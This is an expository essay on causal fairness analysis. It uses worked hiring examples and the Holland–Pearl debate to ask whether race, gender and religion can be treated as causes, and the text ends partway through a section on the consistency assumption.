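# Race, gender and religion as causes in fairness analysis: the problem of intervening on them, and the use of perceptions and mediators instead

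## What does a causal test of fairness ask?

Causal fairness analysis studies whether, and by what route, a characteristic such as race, gender or religion affects a decision about a person, like a job offer, a loan, a university place or a parole ruling. Researchers call such a characteristic a sensitive attribute, meaning that most people think unequal treatment based on it is wrong, or the law forbids it. The central, counterfactual question is whether the decision would have been the same if the person's race, gender or religion had been different.

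American courts have put the question in nearly those words since at least the 1990s, but statisticians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it has a definite meaning. Nobody can assign a race or a religion the way a medical trial assigns a drug. These attributes are also tied to so much else about a person that it is hard to say what should change with them and what should stay the same. Some researchers therefore study related questions instead, such as how employers react to the race they believe an applicant to be, or how much a gap between groups would shrink if schooling or income were more equal. All of them use roughly the same vocabulary, which is easier to learn from an example where the cause is undisputed.

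### Potential outcomes and interventions

Suppose an employment service wants to know whether a short course raises candidates' interview scores. The course is the treatment, which means the condition whose effect the service is studying and which could have been different for each candidate. Y(1) is the score a candidate would get after taking the course, and Y(0) is the score the same candidate would get without it. These two scores are the candidate's potential outcomes. The notation goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The table gives invented figures for four candidates, with parentheses around the values that nobody sees.

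| Candidate | Took the course | Y(0) | Y(1) | Individual effect | Score on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | (50) | 60 | (10) | 60 |
| Ben | no | 70 | (74) | (4) | 70 |
| Carla | yes | (40) | 54 | (14) | 54 |
| Dev | no | 64 | (68) | (4) | 64 |

The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and it is out of reach for every row, because Ana either takes the course before her interview or does not. Most studies aim lower, at the average effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over everyone. Here it is 8 points. (The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, in this case the average effect, is its estimand.)

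In the recorded scores, however, candidates who took the course averaged 57 and those who did not averaged 67, so the course appears to lower scores by 10 points. This is because weaker candidates signed up for it. Prior experience is a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment (taking the course) and the outcome (the score), and so distorts the comparison between candidates who took the course and those who did not. If the course is instead assigned at random, such as by a coin toss, experience no longer affects who takes it, and in a large enough group the people with and without the course will have similar potential outcomes on average. The difference between the two groups' mean recorded scores then estimates the course's average effect.

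Researchers often draw their assumptions as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A confounder has arrows to both the treatment and the outcome. A mediator lies on a path from the treatment to the outcome. If the course builds confidence and confidence raises scores, then confidence is a mediator. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect between the two variables in that direction.

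The computer scientist Judea Pearl added the symbol "do" to distinguish setting a variable's value from observing it. P(Y | T = 1) describes the scores of people who happened to take the course, while P(Y | do(T = 1)) describes the scores if everyone were made to take it. The operation do(T = 1), called an intervention, erases every arrow into T on the graph, fixes T at 1 and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged.

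### From group statistics to causes

Much of the early work on fairness in machine learning compared groups without analyzing causes. Demographic parity requires a decision system to select the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to select the same share of those in each group who would succeed. Predictive parity requires the same share of those selected from each group to succeed. Anyone with the records can check these criteria. But if success rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a system generally cannot satisfy predictive parity while also having equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, so an auditor has to choose between criteria on grounds other than the statistics.

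They can also miss discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagine an employer hiring from a pool that is half men and half women, in which 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women have a criminal conviction. The sensitive attribute is the conviction. The employer hires 6 per cent of men with a conviction and 20 per cent of men without one; for women the figures are 1 and 5 per cent. Within each sex, a conviction cuts the chance of being hired by more than two-thirds. Yet the overall hiring rates are almost equal, at 5.95 per cent for people with convictions and 5.15 per cent for people without. Gender confounds the comparison, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer favours men. If convictions were assigned at random, both groups would be half men and half women, and the employer would hire 3.5 per cent of people with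 convictions and 12.5 per cent of people without.

A gap can also appear when a university ignores gender. In 1973 the six largest graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied and 30 per cent of the women, although four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives two simplified models that both produce a gap of 14 percentage points. In one, the university ignores gender, but 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments, which admit a much larger share of their applicants. In the other, department has no effect on admission and the university adds 14 percentage points to a man's chances. The gap alone cannot distinguish these cases. Department records could, but only if the analyst had already decided that department is a mediator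 and not a confounder, which is a causal judgment.

The law also encouraged causal tests of fairness. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 opinion in which the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reduced job-discrimination cases to one main question: would the employer have treated the worker the same way if the worker had belonged to "a different race" and "everything else" had stayed as it was? Comparing group averages can't answer that question, because it concerns one employee in a situation that never occurred.

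### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the idea into a criterion for algorithms. A decision is fair to a person, on their definition, if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the sensitive attribute, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors that nobody records, and Ŷ the prediction or decision. The requirement is that

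P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible outcome y and every value a′ that A can take. Both sides start from the same facts about the same person, the part after the vertical bar. They differ only in the subscript. On the left A keeps its actual value, and on the right somebody has set it to a′.

To compute the right-hand side an analyst needs a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. An invented hiring example shows how it works. Let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Each applicant has a qualification score Q, and the employer turns it into a hiring score S:

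Q = 60 − 10A + U

S = Q − 5A

Being in the group lowers an applicant's qualifications by 10 points, perhaps through worse schools, and the employer then subtracts 5 more points from the hiring score. U is everything else that affects qualifications, such as effort, talent and luck, and by assumption A does not affect it. For example, an applicant with A = 1 and Q = 58 has a hiring score of 53.

The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl. Abduction infers the background factors from the record. Here 58 = 60 − 10 + U, so U is 8. Action replaces whatever determined A with A = 0 and leaves U unchanged. Prediction then recalculates the results from the equations, which gives Q = 60 + 8 = 68 and S = 68. The applicant would have scored 15 points higher, so the hiring score fails the test. Of those 15 points, 5 come directly from the employer's deduction and 10 come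 through qualifications.

Descriptions of the criterion often leave out those 10 points. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes counterfactual fairness as giving an applicant the same decision if their race or gender were different and all their other attributes stayed the same. In the example, that would mean switching A while keeping Q at 58, and the answer would be 5. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what A does not cause, and let everything downstream of A change with it.

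Because of that choice, a formula can fail the test even after the attribute is deleted from it. An employer who dropped the 5-point deduction and hired on Q alone would still fail, since Q itself changes by 10 when A does. A score of 60 + U passes, because it is 68 for this applicant in either world. But U is not on the application form, so the employer has to use A to calculate it as Q − 60 + 10A. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so pricing on colour alone penalises that group. In the paper's linear version of the case, a regression on both colour and race cancels out the effect of race and passes.

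The researchers tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance-test scores and earlier grades. A predictor that used all the data, including race and sex, had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and one without race and sex had an error of 0.894. Both predictors' results changed when the researchers switched a student's race in the causal model, but hardly changed when they switched sex. Two predictors that used only estimates of background factors were modestly less accurate, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The evidence that these two are fairer is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured fairness inside a causal model that they had assumed to be true.

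Kusner and colleagues argue for testing fairness at the level of individuals, although the average effect is much easier to estimate, because an average of zero could hide strong discrimination against half the population and equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half. Plečko and Bareinboim construct an example in which a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. The direct effect of gender, averaged over applicants of both ages, is zero.

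The individual version compares two outcomes for each person, but the records contain only one, so the other has to come from the equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that such equations are in general unfalsifiable, even for someone who could run every experiment. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that when mediators exist, the data do not determine the individual comparison, even with a complete and correct causal graph. Their construction also works in the hiring example. Suppose U is symmetric around zero and the qualification equation reverses its sign for the disadvantaged group, so that whatever helps members of one group hurts members of the other. The graph and every distribution an analyst could observe stay the same. But the applicant with Q = 58 now has U = −8, and would have scored 52 with A = 0, one point worse than in reality. Few people would find this second model plausible,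 but an analyst could reject it only for that reason, because the data cannot rule it out.

Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to older criteria. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also meets demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In the paper's tests, two simple benchmark methods also beat three published counterfactual-fairness algorithms on several data sets. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), a reply, rejects the equivalence in its title. Kusner and colleagues had proved a narrower link, that a counterfactually fair predictor meets demographic parity if the recorded features determine the background factors exactly and the predictor's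 other inputs are independent of A given those factors. The hiring example meets these conditions. Its score, 60 + U, has the same distribution in both groups, so an auditor checking for demographic parity would pass it without a causal model. The proof does not apply when an analyst can only guess at U from the record.

### Forbidding some paths and allowing others

Under counterfactual fairness, all 15 points count against the employer. Many people would blame the employer for the 5-point deduction and the school system for the other 10. Path-specific fairness is meant to reflect that distinction. Someone first decides which paths from the attribute to the decision are unfair, and the test then covers only those paths.

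Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination this way, as an effect of the sensitive attribute along disallowed paths. Their main tool is the nested potential outcome Y(a, M(a′)), which is the outcome if the attribute were a while the mediator M took the value it would have had under a′. For the job applicant, S(0, Q(1)) is the score if the employer treated the applicant as a member of group 0 but the applicant kept the qualifications they have as a member of group 1. Nabi and Shpitser read the Seventh Circuit's sentence as a description of this quantity, where "a different race" corresponds to the first value, 0, and "everything else" to the second, Q(1).

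Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, use a similar definition and set the attribute to a baseline value along the unfair links only. With A = 0 as the baseline, their correction gives the applicant with A = 1 and Q = 58 a different score for each view of which links are unfair.

| Paths judged unfair | Qualifications used | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58 | 53 |
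| the employer's deduction only | 58 | 58 |
| the path through qualifications only | 68 | 63 |
| both | 68 | 68 |

If both paths count as unfair, the test is the same as counterfactual fairness. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) also derives this special case.

The two teams disagree about how to produce a fair decision. Nabi and Shpitser find the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the unfair effect stays within chosen bounds, and make predictions from that hypothetical fair world. Chiappa and Gillam object that this procedure must average over every variable on an unfair path, which discards information about the individual. An employer who judged the path through qualifications unfair would end up ignoring each applicant's qualifications. Chiappa and Gillam's correction removes the group's 10-point penalty but keeps the individual's U.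 It should therefore predict better, but it depends on recovering U, which requires the kind of equation that the data cannot confirm.

Neither method determines which paths are unfair, and the mathematics is the same whichever view one takes. Nabi and Shpitser call this a domain-specific issue, giving the example of a fitness test, which may be appropriate for a construction worker but not for an accountant. The Berkeley admissions case is harder to judge. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of gender through choice of department is not unfair, while Kusner and colleagues accept it only if the choice was really under the applicant's control. The original 1975 study of the data attributed women's concentration in crowded and poorly funded fields to earlier schooling and socialisation, which casts doubt on how much control they had.

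### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024), the monograph that grew out of the 2022 preprint, starts instead from the gap in outcomes that an auditor observes between groups. An analyst first sorts the variables into four kinds: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the mediators that the attribute may affect, and the confounders, which are associated with the attribute but are not its effects. The analyst then divides the gap into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the outcome, and the indirect effect runs through the mediators. The spurious effect comes from the confounders, so the attribute does not cause it.

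In the hiring example, with U averaging zero, the mean score is 60 in group 0 and 45 in group 1. The direct effect of moving from 0 to 1, with qualifications held at their group-0 level, is 55 − 60 = −5. Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect effect for the reverse move, from 1 to 0, which gives 55 − 45 = +10. They therefore subtract it from the direct effect, and the result, −5 − 10 = −15, is the difference between the group means. They also subtract the spurious part, which they define in the same reverse direction, but it is zero here because nothing in the example is associated with A except through A's own effects.

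In Broward County, Florida, the risk-assessment tool COMPAS was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-White defendants as high-risk than White ones. Prior offences, juvenile record and the degree of the charge are possible mediators. Age and sex are not effects of race, but both are associated with it in this data set, so some of the 9 points may reflect a difference in age between the groups. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the same three-way split to the effect of race on a recidivism score.

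Plečko and Bareinboim map the parts of a gap onto two doctrines of American anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment, the use of the attribute itself in a decision, corresponds to the direct effect, and fairness requires at least ruling that out. Disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group, adds the indirect and spurious effects, except for whatever the employer can defend as a business necessity. This seems a fair translation of the doctrines, but it depends heavily on how variables are classified, and researchers classify them differently. Plečko and Bareinboim give the postcode as an example of a confounder, while Kusner and colleagues draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood in an example about policing, because housing is segregated. The same part of a gap therefore counts as spurious on one graph and as an indirect effect of race on the other.

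### Setting the attribute

Demographic parity uses only the values of A that people actually have, but every causal quantity in this section also requires setting A to a value that some people don't have. Counterfactual fairness takes an applicant with A = 1 and sets A to 0. A path-specific test gives A two values at once, one for the employer's deduction and another for the applicant's schooling. Even the spurious effect, which is meant to be the non-causal remainder, compares what people with A = 1 received with what people with A = 0 would have received had A been set to 1.

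Changing a protected attribute in a model takes one line. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) writes it as A := a′, recalculates the remaining features, and counts how many rejections become acceptances and how many acceptances become rejections. Kusner and colleagues did much the same with police records of 38,609 stops of men in New York in 2014, in which officers arrested 12.1 per cent of the White men and 19.8 per cent of the Black Hispanic men. They used their model to compute whether each man would have been arrested had he been White. It is much less clear what would have to happen to a man at the time of his stop for that line to describe it.

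Researchers who use the method have given several answers. Plečko and Bareinboim, in the preprint, write that "no one intends or believes" that the intervention is literal, and that the quantity has a clear meaning once a model is in place. That is true, but the difficulty then moves to the model, whose equations must stay correct when A changes and nothing else upstream does. Nabi and Shpitser treat gender as something nature randomises at conception, which answers the worry about confounding for gender but does little for race or religion. Kusner and colleagues describe the intervention as shorthand for a set of more specific interventions, each of which may be feasible alone but which can't all be carried out together. They think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and add that experiments that randomise the names on job applications intervene on one aspect of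 race, how others perceive it. But the effect can't be calculated until the specific interventions are stated. For the job applicant, changing only what the employer sees on the day makes a difference of 5 points, and also changing whatever lowered the applicant's qualifications brings the difference to 15.

Some recent audits avoid the question by making weaker claims. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, points out that switching an applicant's race while keeping the postcode fixed can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the population. It compares applicants with similar real people instead, and explicitly claims no causal validity for the result. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralises the features that stand in for a sensitive attribute and records whether the hiring system's decision changes.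 This needs no causal model and shows an auditor how the system uses its inputs, but not how the applicant came to have them, which is where 10 of the 15 points came from.

The disagreement over whether anyone may set A is older than the algorithms. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), a paper on educational testing, describes two camps. One, whose best-known member is the statistician Paul Holland, excludes race and gender as treatments because nobody can meaningfully assign them to a person. The other follows Pearl and allows causal claims about things nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, if the analyst states the claims as hypothetical interventions within a model.

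## Must a cause be something that could be manipulated?

The case for excluding race and gender as treatments comes mainly from *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986). The article is about causation in general and mentions race only in passing, but researchers keep returning to it in later disputes about race.

### Holland's argument

For Holland, the effect of a treatment t on a unit u (a person, say, or a plot of land), relative to an alternative c, is the difference between the unit's two potential outcomes:

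Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

An effect therefore always compares two conditions. "The course raised Ana's score" is incomplete without saying what Ana would have done instead. The unit must also have been able to receive either condition, since otherwise one side of the comparison refers to nothing. Schooling can be a cause, because a pupil who had one kind of lesson could have had another. According to Holland, race and gender cannot be causes because they are attributes, and a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. *Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) keeps to this position, distinguishing the causes a unit undergoes from the attributes it possesses.

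Formally, suppose an attribute A has two values, a and b. An analyst can define Y_a(u) for every unit with the value a, and Y_b(u) for every unit with the value b. But no unit has both values, so the difference Y_a(u) − Y_b(u) is not defined for any unit.

This goes further than the usual problem that researchers see only one of the two potential outcomes. Nobody saw the 50 that Ana would have scored without the interview course, but it is a definite number. If the table's columns were "as a Black woman" and "as a White woman", then on Holland's view one of Ana's two cells would have no value, so no data could fill it.

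Holland illustrates the point with three explanations of why a student did well on an exam: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Only the coaching clearly fits the definition, because the teacher might not have coached her. He says the first explanation means only that women did better on the exam than men. He leaves the second unresolved because studying is voluntary, and religion raises the same difficulty. Holland and Donald Rubin, the statistician whose model he was using, summarized the restriction as "no causation without manipulation".

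If Holland is right that an arrow from an attribute to an outcome is "meaningless", much of causal fairness analysis is in doubt, because nearly every causal graph in the field has one. He still gives race a smaller role, since the effect of a genuine treatment can differ between racial groups. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, give a similar example involving sex. The experts behind new British drinking guidelines reviewed the effects of alcohol in men and women separately, and recommended the same limit for both. They had to imagine people drinking more or less, but did not have to imagine any man as a woman. Comparing effects between groups is useful for setting guidelines, but it doesn't help a job applicant who suspects discrimination, because she is asking about the effect of her race itself.

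The formal step also does not distinguish attributes from treatments. Holland leaves the difference undefined for an attribute because A(u) is either a or b and never both, but the same is true of a treatment. Ana either took the course or did not, and Holland still allows her two potential outcomes. The two cases differ only if Ana could have skipped the course but could not have been of another race, and the notation does not establish that.

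Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, rejects both premises of the argument that race is not a cause. The first is this hidden premise, that race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody of one race could have been of another. If that were true, no statement of the form "had she been White, she would have earned more" could be true, except in an empty sense, and the individual effect of race would be undefined. The second premise is that every cause has a defined individual effect. Together, the two premises would imply that race is not a cause.

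Marcellesi disputes the second claim with one of Holland's own examples. Holland denies that achievement in primary school can be a cause of a pupil's choice of secondary school, because he finds it difficult to conceive of achievement as a treatment. Yet a pupil's results can determine which schools offer a place. Marcellesi concludes that some real causes fall outside the potential-outcomes framework. That seems right, but it is of little use to an auditor who wants to know how much an applicant lost because of her race, since there is no such amount to report if race is a cause with no defined individual effect.

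Marcellesi's objection to the first claim matters more. Holland infers that because race could not be a treatment in an experiment, it could not have been different. Marcellesi replies that something can be possible even if no possible experiment would bring it about. He proposes a different slogan, "No causation without counterfactual states".

### Four things the maxim might require

Holland writes that causes are things that could, "in principle", be treatments in experiments. This could mean at least four things: that someone can change the variable now, that changing it would be ethical, that the change is conceivable, or that the variable can change while other things about the person stay the same.

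Holland says that practical and ethical obstacles may limit researchers to hypothetical experiments, and he regards whether smoking causes lung cancer as a causal question even though nobody would assign people to smoke. Some of his followers have been stricter. Elwert, in *Causation and Manipulation III*, complains that some population scientists refuse to count marriage or divorce as a cause because no experimenter controls who marries. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, takes Holland's motto, "no causation without manipulation", to rule out anything that people could never influence.

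Even Greiner's reading excludes too much. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong repeats the philosopher James Woodward's example of how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away. Nobody can move the moon, and any physical process that moved it might disturb other things, but we can still calculate the answer from Newtonian mechanics. Medical researchers also ask such questions. Daniel and colleagues cite a study of how many deaths in intensive care would have been avoided if no patient had caught an infection in hospital. No known measure prevents every such infection, but the question is clear enough to investigate.

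Conceivability is harder to assess, because people differ in what they can conceive. Holland could not picture school achievement as a treatment, while Marcellesi can easily picture an experiment on race. People can also imagine a change vaguely, without knowing what it would consist of. Daniel and colleagues therefore ask for specificity. They consider the claim that a group of White people would have had a 20 per cent lower risk of some disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". It is unclear whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, or whether they would have different genes, and if so, which. It is also unclear whether their own families would have brought them up, or similar Afro-Caribbean families, and similar in what respect. By contrast, it is easy to say what it would mean for a woman not to have inherited a harmful mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.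 Her other genes and her surroundings at that moment would stay the same.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that the fourth requirement, independent variation, is the important one. Randomised trials rely on it, because they vary the treatment while everything else about the groups stays the same on average. If a person could not be in the other group without all of their characteristics being different too, nobody could distinguish the claim that the group makes a difference from the claim that it merely indicates what kind of person someone is. Weinberger thinks this also answers Holland's worry about identity, because if race could vary independently of a person's other properties, it would not matter whether philosophers counted the result as the same person.

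American employment law also appears to assume that one factor can vary independently of the others. In a 2020 opinion quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the Supreme Court describes its causal test as changing "one thing at a time" and checking whether the result changes.

For the total effect of race, as in counterfactual fairness, changing "one thing at a time" has to include changing whatever race affects. Applying the requirement therefore takes knowledge of which of a person's characteristics are effects of the attribute, which are independent of it and which are part of it.

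### Race, gender and religion as treatments

Nobody can change a person's race at will today, and an experiment that assigned race would be wrong, but neither fact settles whether race has effects. Marcellesi tries to show that such an experiment is at least possible. If biological and environmental factors together determine a person's race, researchers could randomly assign both sets of factors to embryos thirty days after conception, using genetic engineering for the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers for the environmental ones. Marcellesi grants that this would be morally objectionable and is presumably beyond present technology, but says that it breaks no law of logic or nature.

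Dong replies that the researchers in this story assign genetic engineering and an upbringing, not race. They would also have to decide which genes to change. There is probably no set of gene variants that identifies a race, and genetic variation within a race may be larger than the average difference between races, so different choices could lead to different outcomes. Marcellesi concedes that if belonging to a race means having ancestors who belonged to it, the experiment does not assign race. As Dong points out, a girl's race could not then change unless her ancestors' race changed too. Some writers go further and argue that race cannot be separated from the social position that comes with it.

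Gender is easier than race in one respect, because, as Dong notes, the sex chromosomes normally determine sex, whereas nothing so simple determines race. "Suppose this embryo had received an X chromosome from the father instead of a Y" is about as specific as the BRCA1 example, although it changes many more genes. This change gives a fairly clear meaning to the total effect of sex from conception onwards, which could be the right quantity for a study of lifetime earnings. It doesn't give a similarly clear meaning to the direct effect of sex on, say, the choice of a university subject in a world where biases about sex stay fixed. Dong doubts that anyone could estimate that effect, because all the available data come from societies in which those biases exist.

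Some people also change gender as adults. Elwert mentions the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who transitioned in her fifties, as an apparent exception to the rule that gender cannot be manipulated, but still finds it hard to think of anyone changing gender with all else equal. A transition may change a person's name, hormones and appearance, but not their childhood or schooling. Colleagues who know about it may also react to the transition itself. Suppose a woman's pay falls after she transitions. Her employer may pay women less or be hostile to transgender people, or she may have lost pay during time off for treatment. The fall in pay is evidence about the effect of transitioning at that age and in that workplace, but inferring what she would have earned had she been born female requires further assumptions.

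Religion gets less attention in this dispute, although it seems the easiest of the three to change. Adults convert or leave their religion, and no one thinks they have become different people. But conversion raises the difficulty that Holland found with studying. Preventing a student from studying is not the same as her deciding not to study. A researcher could define studying as hours with "nose in book", but that only measures something about her. Likewise, a forced conversion differs from a sincere one, and attendance at services measures only one part of religion.

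Holland describes an experimental design that partly avoids the problem. Researchers encourage some students to study and not others, then record who studied and how everyone scored. The encouragement is clearly a treatment, even if studying is not. Similarly, a researcher could invite randomly chosen people to join a congregation. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would give the effect of the invitation. If the invitation affects people only by leading some of them to join, the experiment also gives the average effect of joining on those the invitation persuaded.

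Even that would not show how religion affects a job application. In the invented hiring example, the attribute could instead be membership of a religious minority. The 10 points lost through schooling would then result from growing up in the minority, and the employer would deduct 5 points from anyone believed to belong to it. The applicant's religion could have been different in several ways.

| What is different | Qualifications | Hiring score | Effect on score |
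|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58 | 53 | – |
| the applicant converted last month and the employer does not know | 58 | 53 | 0 |
| the applicant converted last month and the employer knows | 58 | 58 | 5 |
| the applicant grew up in the majority religion | 68 | 68 | 15 |

The last three rows describe situations that could happen to real people, and in each the applicant belongs to the majority religion. An applicant who really converted might also lose the support of relatives or gain useful contacts, which the equations leave out. So "the effect of religion" is not a single quantity, even though people can change their religion. Conversion is also usually the wrong comparison, because an applicant who says that an employer rejected her for being Muslim is not asking what would have happened if she had converted.

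### Effects without anyone to bring them about

Other researchers deny that a cause must be something that could be manipulated. Pearl (2018) argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. On this view, sex is a cause because hormone levels and height depend on it. He sees manipulation as only a convenient way to find such relationships, which exist whether or not anyone intervenes.

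Pearl's main example is obesity. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same body-mass index but lead to different risks of death. Pearl answers that they confuse the effect of obesity with the side effects of the methods of changing it. The expression do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal, imaginary change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the bodily processes that respond to fat. It doesn't matter that no doctor could make that change. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without also changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet people sensibly say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride feels.

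Such claims can still be tested. Experimenters cannot make people stop smoking, but they can vary cigarette advertising, and Pearl says researchers can use such experiments to estimate the effect of smoking on cancer. Under certain conditions, diet trials that also record obesity can reveal the effect of obesity in the same way. For exercise trials, Dong suggests using separate evidence on how exercise affects mortality by routes other than obesity, and subtracting that part from the total effect.

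Pearl also thinks these effects are useful to people who care only about policy. The effect of smoking on cancer is a biological fact that should hold in many places, whereas the effect of an advertising ban depends on the local culture. Someone who knows how smoking affects cancer can use that knowledge to assess taxes, bans and school programmes. If smoking had no effect on cancer, none of these policies could reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

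This convincingly answers anyone who thinks a cause must be something people can directly control, but it works less well for race than for obesity. In Pearl's examples, people can at least change the variable indirectly: diet changes obesity, advertising changes smoking, and heating a gas changes its pressure. An invitation might change religion indirectly too, but there is no obvious equivalent for race. Researchers can test parts of a causal model that includes race, for example by varying the names on job applications, but such an experiment does not measure how race affected the applicants' schooling.

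It is also unclear what do(race = x) would change. Obesity is not perfectly defined either, and Pearl accepts that body-mass index is only a crude measure of it, but researchers can list bodily measurements that describe it better. People disagree about what belongs on such a list for race, and so about what should count as "everything else". Dong's main complaint about Pearl's paper is that it seems to treat race like a biological attribute. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, a machine-learning paper, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) also reject Holland's restriction and consider the effects of immutable attributes "particularly useful in a fairness context". These effects may be useful, but their usefulness does not settle what an analyst should change when intervening on race.

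The philosopher Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour took Pearl's side in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Daniel and colleagues regard the argument as "something of a storm in a teacup", because philosophers and epidemiologists tend to make different kinds of claim, such as "exposure E is a cause of disease D" and "exposure E raises the risk of disease D by 20 per cent". They think it would be very strange to say that race and sex cannot be E in the first kind of claim, but they think using them in the second requires care.

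This distinction resolves much of the dispute. The first claim is true of race if some change in race, on some reasonable understanding, would change the outcome. The second claim requires everyone to know which change the speaker means, because different changes have effects of different sizes. Glymour and Glymour can therefore be right about the claim in their title while Holland is right to distrust a number labelled "the effect of race". Most causal measures of fairness are such numbers. Tolbert argues in *Causal Agnosticism About Race* that it is reasonable to withhold judgment even on whether race is a cause, because certain conditions must hold before anyone can infer that something is one.

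### Too many possible interventions

Weinberger argues that when researchers call a variable non-manipulable, the problem is often that there are too many ways to intervene on it, not that there are none. This fits most of these cases. To intervene on race, an experimenter could change a person's appearance, how others in a particular setting see that person, or perhaps even whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities. Each is a different experiment and can have a different result. Statisticians treat this as a problem of several versions of one treatment. Weinberger's first recommendation, which he takes from Woodward, is that researchers always say which intervention they mean.

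Marcellesi imagines a society with two racial groups, A and B, and a single employer, who pays members of A 30 per cent less for equivalent work because he believes their work is worth less. The workers are identical in education, experience, effort and everything else that could affect their wages. It seems plainly true that a worker in group A would have earned more had she been in group B. Dong doubts that this tells us much about real societies, where racial groups differ in many ways, which makes race hard to define. That is a fair objection to using the example as proof that race is a cause. But the example does support Weinberger's criterion, because the counterfactual is clear only once Marcellesi has removed every other difference between the groups.

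The maxim therefore holds only in a much weaker form than the slogan suggests. The change need not be feasible or ethical, but anyone who states the size of an effect should say what would be different about the person, from what time, and what would stay the same, in enough detail that two readers would imagine the same situation. This requirement applies to estimates of effects, not to every use of the word "cause". Sex at conception and religious conversion at a stated age come close to meeting it. "Had this applicant been of another race" does not meet it until someone adds these details, and writing A := a′ in a model does not add them.

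A clearly described intervention can still be the wrong one, so Weinberger also requires researchers to show that their chosen intervention is a suitable test of discrimination. Marcellesi's embryo experiment fails this requirement, even if everyone could agree on which genes and which mothers to swap. If a woman rejected by an employer had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she would probably have had a different education and career, and might never have applied for the job. Researchers could therefore learn very little from what would have happened to her in that life about why this employer rejected her.

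## Which assumptions of causal inference fail when race or sex is the treatment?

Suppose an analyst settles on a clearly described treatment, a person's race or sex from conception onwards. The analyst still has to estimate its effect from records in which nobody appears under both values. Statisticians get from one to the other with a few standard assumptions. Let A be the attribute, Y the decision and X the variables fixed before the treatment. The assumptions allow the analyst to write

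E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] = E[Y | A = a, X = x].

The left-hand side is the average outcome that everyone with features x would have if their attribute were a. The right-hand side is an average that anyone with the records can calculate. Exchangeability justifies the first equality, and consistency justifies the second. Positivity ensures that the group on the right contains at least one person. A well-run drug trial satisfies all three assumptions more or less by design. When race or sex is the treatment, all three are in doubt, and more data would remove only some of the doubts.

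### Consistency and the versions of a treatment

Consistency requires a person's recorded outcome to equal their potential outcome under the treatment they actually had:

Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0)

This presupposes that Y(1), the outcome under treatment, is a single number for each person. If a drug trial gave some patients 10 milligrams and others 50, and recorded them all as "treated", the same patient could have two different outcomes under treatment, depending on the dose. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, an article on causal methods for anthropologists, points out that different versions of a treatment are not a problem as long as they all have the same effect.

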